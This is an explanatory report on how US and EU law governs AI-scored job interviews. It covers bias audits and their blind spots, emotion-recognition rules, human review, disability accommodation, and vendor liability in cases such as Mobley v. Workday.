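The median is a poor cut-off for interviews that screen out most applicants. In the hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues, men reached the text-only tool's top tenth at about half the rate of women. If the scores followed a bell curve, the same gap in average scores would give men an impact ratio of about 0.82 at the median. A city audit of the scores could therefore report a ratio of 0.82 when the ratio for an employer's shortlist of the top tenth was about 0.5.

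Employers also decide whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's narrow definition, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the interview score and the résumé equal weight could conclude that it needs no audit.

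Few employers seem to have published a bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer ignored the law or decided its tools weren't covered.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The fines, up to $1,500 per violation per day, are modest for a large employer (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

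Illinois has a narrower requirement. Since 2022, employers that rely solely on AI analysis of videos to choose who gets an in-person interview have had to report the race and ethnicity of the people they advance, reject and hire. An employer could probably avoid this by having a recruiter review the AI's choices, even if the recruiter never changes one.

California requires no audit, but under its civil rights regulations, a court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. If an employer relies on a weak audit there, the other side can attack it, even if the same audit could satisfy the law in New York.

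Colorado's new law doesn't require bias testing either. It replaced a 2024 statute that never took effect, and Skadden calls it a narrower framework focused on transparency. It does require vendors to tell employers about a tool's known limitations and about updates likely to change its results. For example, a vendor that switches speech recognition software would probably have to notify its customers.

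In the EU, the high-risk rules will require vendors to examine their training and test data for bias. Vendors will find that difficult without knowing candidates' ethnicity or disabilities, which European privacy law treats as sensitive data. The Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### What would a bias audit miss?

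An audit like New York's compares groups' results without checking whether the scores mean anything. A program that scored candidates at random would get impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample. A program that counted the letters in each answer would too, if the groups gave answers of similar length.

Unreliable scoring can make a biased tool look better, so an employer could improve its published impact ratio by choosing a less reliable scorer. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by half a standard deviation when a perfectly consistent scorer rates them. The impact ratio at the median would be about 0.67. If a language model had the same bias but a reliability of only 0.16, the lowest figure in the July 2026 audit of nine models, its random variation would shrink the gap to 0.5 × √0.16, or 0.2 standard deviations, and the ratio would rise to about 0.85.

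Transcription errors would show up in the impact ratios only if they lowered the scores of a race or sex as a whole. If errors spoiled the scores of 2% of a group, its impact ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.98, too small a drop to prompt an investigation. The categories are also too broad to isolate accents. An Indian programmer with a strong accent and a Californian of Chinese descent both count as Asian, and the law doesn't require data on first language.

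An audit based on scores leaves out some of the people who have the worst problems with these interviews. HireVue's system gives no score when it finds too little content in an answer, and many applicants give up before finishing.

Local Law 144 doesn't cover disability or age. Adding disability to the audit would be of limited help, because many candidates don't disclose a disability and disabilities differ so much. A tool could assess deaf candidates very unfairly and dyslexic candidates fairly, and the average for all disabled candidates might still look fine. Tests with recordings from people who stammer, use speech devices or have deaf accents would be much more informative, and applicants wouldn't have to disclose anything.

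The EU's high-risk rules come closer to addressing these problems because they require appropriate accuracy and robustness, as well as checks for bias. But the European standards meant to set out these requirements have to define what "appropriate" means for an interview score. Agreement with human raters would be the easiest measure for a vendor to supply.

### Faces, voices and emotions

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the banned practices and recruitment tools among the high-risk ones. The Commission's guidelines apply the workplace ban to job candidates, so it covers interviews too. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but neither would normally apply to an interview. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is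 higher.

The Act treats voices and transcripts differently because it defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The definition therefore covers software that labels a candidate "anxious" because of a trembling voice or a tight jaw, but not software that labels "I was thrilled" in a transcript as positive, since that software works from the meaning of the words. The Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude the analysis of written text but include the analysis of how someone types.

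So a typed chat can still fall under the ban. For example, software that measured the rhythm of a candidate's keystrokes to detect stress would be using biometric data.

The Act's ban also doesn't cover software that detects an obvious expression or vocal characteristic, such as a smile or a whisper, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. A tool that measures whether a call-centre candidate speaks slowly enough to be understood would probably be lawful. One that measures smiling and predicts "friendliness" is harder to classify. Friendliness could be a personality trait, a way of behaving or another name for an emotion, and a vendor can't make a banned system lawful just by renaming its output.

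Under the same definition, a system could infer "composure" or "enthusiasm" from word choice and stay outside the ban, even with no better evidence than a system that used the voice. It would still be high-risk if an employer used it to evaluate candidates, because that class covers systems intended to analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates, whether they use words, voices or faces. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields where the high-risk rules now start in December 2027.

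Vendors have an incentive to launch products before then, because the Act's high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only after a significant change in design. AI interviewers change often, so disputes over what counts as significant seem likely.

American rules on analysing faces and voices are more scattered. Under California's civil rights regulations, analysing an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate on grounds such as race, national origin, gender or disability. The regulations do not ban this analysis, but an employer may have to offer an accommodation to avoid breaking the law. The regulations also list the analysis of "word choice" in online interviews as an example of an automated decision system, so a California employer whose system reads only the words has the same general duty not to discriminate.

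A 2008 Illinois biometric privacy law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. Ordinary recordings and transcripts aren't voiceprints. Since 2020, Maryland has required employers to get a signed waiver before using facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview.

Brendan Baker, who had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS, alleged in a lawsuit that its HireVue interview judged honesty from facial expressions and intonation, and so amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts law forbids in hiring. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. A judge has to accept the applicant's account as true at that stage, so the ruling doesn't establish how CVS used the software. A text-only scorer would be harder to describe as a lie detector, but a vendor that advertised an "integrity"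 score based on transcripts might still face a similar claim.

### Human review

Many employers say that their systems are advisory and that a recruiter makes the final decision. Whether this satisfies the law depends on what the recruiter actually does.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, including explicit consent, but the person can still usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, holding that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

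The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores interviews. If recruiters nearly always reject people in the bottom tier, the score may count as the decision even though a recruiter issues the rejection. The high-risk rules will also require competent people to oversee the system. They must be able to disregard its output and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

Colorado gives a rejected candidate the right to ask for "meaningful human review". Under the law, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and must not default to the system's output.

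For a spoken interview, the primary evidence is presumably the recording. A reviewer who reread only the transcript could repeat the software's mistake, as in the example where "we can't add the feature" became "we can". But listening to the recording could bring back the bias against accents that a transcript helps to avoid. The law doesn't address this conflict.

The candidate can also ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data. A misheard sentence seems to qualify, since it is a factual error about what somebody said. But the law excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from the right to correction, so correcting the transcript doesn't automatically change the score. The candidate would also have to ask for a review.

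This right has two practical limits. The employer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with 40,000 applicants could easily argue that reviews would be unreasonable. If a review takes place a month after rejection, someone else may already have the job.

California's new privacy rules apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, and only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them if a person who understands the output considers it along with other information and has the power to change the decision. In Colorado, a score can be covered whenever it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". A recruiter using the same tool in both states could therefore trigger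 the duties in Colorado but not in California.

### Accommodation

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations unless they would cause undue hardship. Employers must not use tests that tend to screen out disabled people unless the tests are job-related and necessary for the business. They must also give tests in a way that measures the intended skill rather than a candidate's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills.

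The last provision applies closely to speech recognition. If an interview is supposed to measure problem solving but gives a deaf candidate a low score because the software mistranscribed the answers, it has measured speech instead. The candidate doesn't need to show that deaf people score lower on average, so a good impact ratio wouldn't rebut the claim. An employer hiring for a job that really depends on clear speech would have a stronger case, but would still have to explain why software that can't transcribe a deaf accent is a good test of whether customers could understand the candidate.

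A complaint against the financial software company Intuit raises these issues. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed it in March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) describes the applicant, D.K., as an Indigenous deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit for several years, receiving positive feedback and annual bonuses, when she applied for promotion to seasonal manager.

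According to the complaint, Intuit had her take an automated HireVue video interview. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) summarises the allegations that some of the spoken questions and instructions had no subtitles and that the software couldn't accurately convert her speech to text. She asked for captions written by a person, and the complaint alleges that Intuit refused. The National Law Review reports that, after rejecting her, Intuit allegedly passed on automated feedback that included advice to "practice active listening".

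Intuit said the complaint was without merit and that the company provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the complaint rested on a mistaken assumption about the technology and that Intuit hadn't used HireVue's AI-based assessment in this interview.

These are competing accounts, not findings. If HireVue is right, no scoring model misjudged D.K.'s transcript, and the dispute is mainly about whether she could follow the questions. That would still be serious under disability law, because captions are an ordinary accommodation and Intuit would have been responsible for providing them regardless of who scored the answers. If the ACLU is right, the case involves both tasks that software can take over, interviewing and scoring, because D.K. would have had trouble following the questions and the software would have had trouble interpreting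 her answers.

The AI-specific rules add little on accommodation. New York City's notice must include instructions for requesting an accommodation or an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide an alternative. Colorado requires employers to make their notices and explanations accessible to disabled people and people with limited English, but that duty doesn't extend to the interview itself. The duty to change the interview comes from the older disability laws.

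### Who is liable?

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer programs a tool to reject women. Disparate impact occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend it. Most complaints about automated scoring concern disparate impact.

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has up to three steps. The candidate must show that a particular practice causes the difference in outcomes. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, usually with a validity study as evidence. Even if that defence succeeds, the candidate can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good alternative with less disparate impact.

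The third step could matter when an employer chooses between text and video. If a text-only score predicted performance as well as a multimodal one and produced smaller group differences, rejected candidates could argue that the employer should have used the text-only score. Candidates from a group that did worse on transcripts could make the same argument for the multimodal score.

Reducing a gap in scores between groups carries its own legal risk. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different pass marks, on the basis of race or sex. HireVue penalises group differences during training but then applies the same weights to everyone, which is easier to defend than adding points to some candidates' scores afterwards. Someone could still argue that the company chose those weights because of their effect on particular groups.

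The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. It had already withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so candidates can still sue, and state agencies can enforce their own laws. More of the burden of enforcement now falls on candidates, who may not know that software scored them and usually have only 180 or 300 days to file a charge.

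*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether applicants can sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. He applied for one of the jobs at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The case concerns application screening rather than interviews, but a vendor that scores interviews faces much the same question.

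Workday argued that it only supplies software and that the federal statutes don't cover it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting or advancing candidates. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that the company finds workers for employers.

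Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it don't know what it does. The employers would have no discriminatory intent, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job, writing that the distinction "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

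Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations could support a claim, not that Workday had discriminated. At that stage, a judge must assume that the allegations are true. Under the ruling, a vendor can still argue that its tool merely informs the employer's decision. For an interview vendor whose software sorts candidates into tiers, that argument would be easier to make if recruiters often advanced people from the bottom tier, and much harder if they never watched those people's interviews.

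The case has since grown. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law, even for people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as "proxy indicators" of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday replied that the claims were false, that its tools don't make hiring decisions, and that they look only at qualifications, not protected traits.

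If the proxy theory succeeds, it could matter for transcripts, which contain many similar clues. An applicant might describe returning to work after an illness, or substitute many words because they stammer. Either could act as a proxy for disability, even if nobody mentions one.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The company also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

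That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would show how often that happens, and to whom. Workday's point about missing evidence is stronger, but it also shows why notice matters, because people can't easily prove that a tool scored them if nobody told them at the time. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins on the age claim, the people who joined would have to sue individually, which few are likely to do over a job they didn't get.

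Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, a provision that Mills calls the strictest of its kind in any state. Colorado's law contains a similar clause. It also divides fault between vendor and employer according to how much each contributed, but the vendor is responsible only if the employer used the tool as intended. Colorado's law also voids contract clauses that would shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other.

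If a vendor had documented that its speech recognition transcribed deaf accents poorly, for example, and the employer used it on deaf candidates anyway, more of the fault would probably lie with the employer. The vendor would probably be more at fault if it knew about the problem and didn't disclose it.

Candidates can't sue under Colorado's notice and review rules, only under existing discrimination law. The attorney general enforces those rules and, until 2030, usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the attorney general's office kept the January start date in its October 2026 draft rules but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce,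 wants at least a year's delay and objects that such a statement doesn't bind the office later. Legislators gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.
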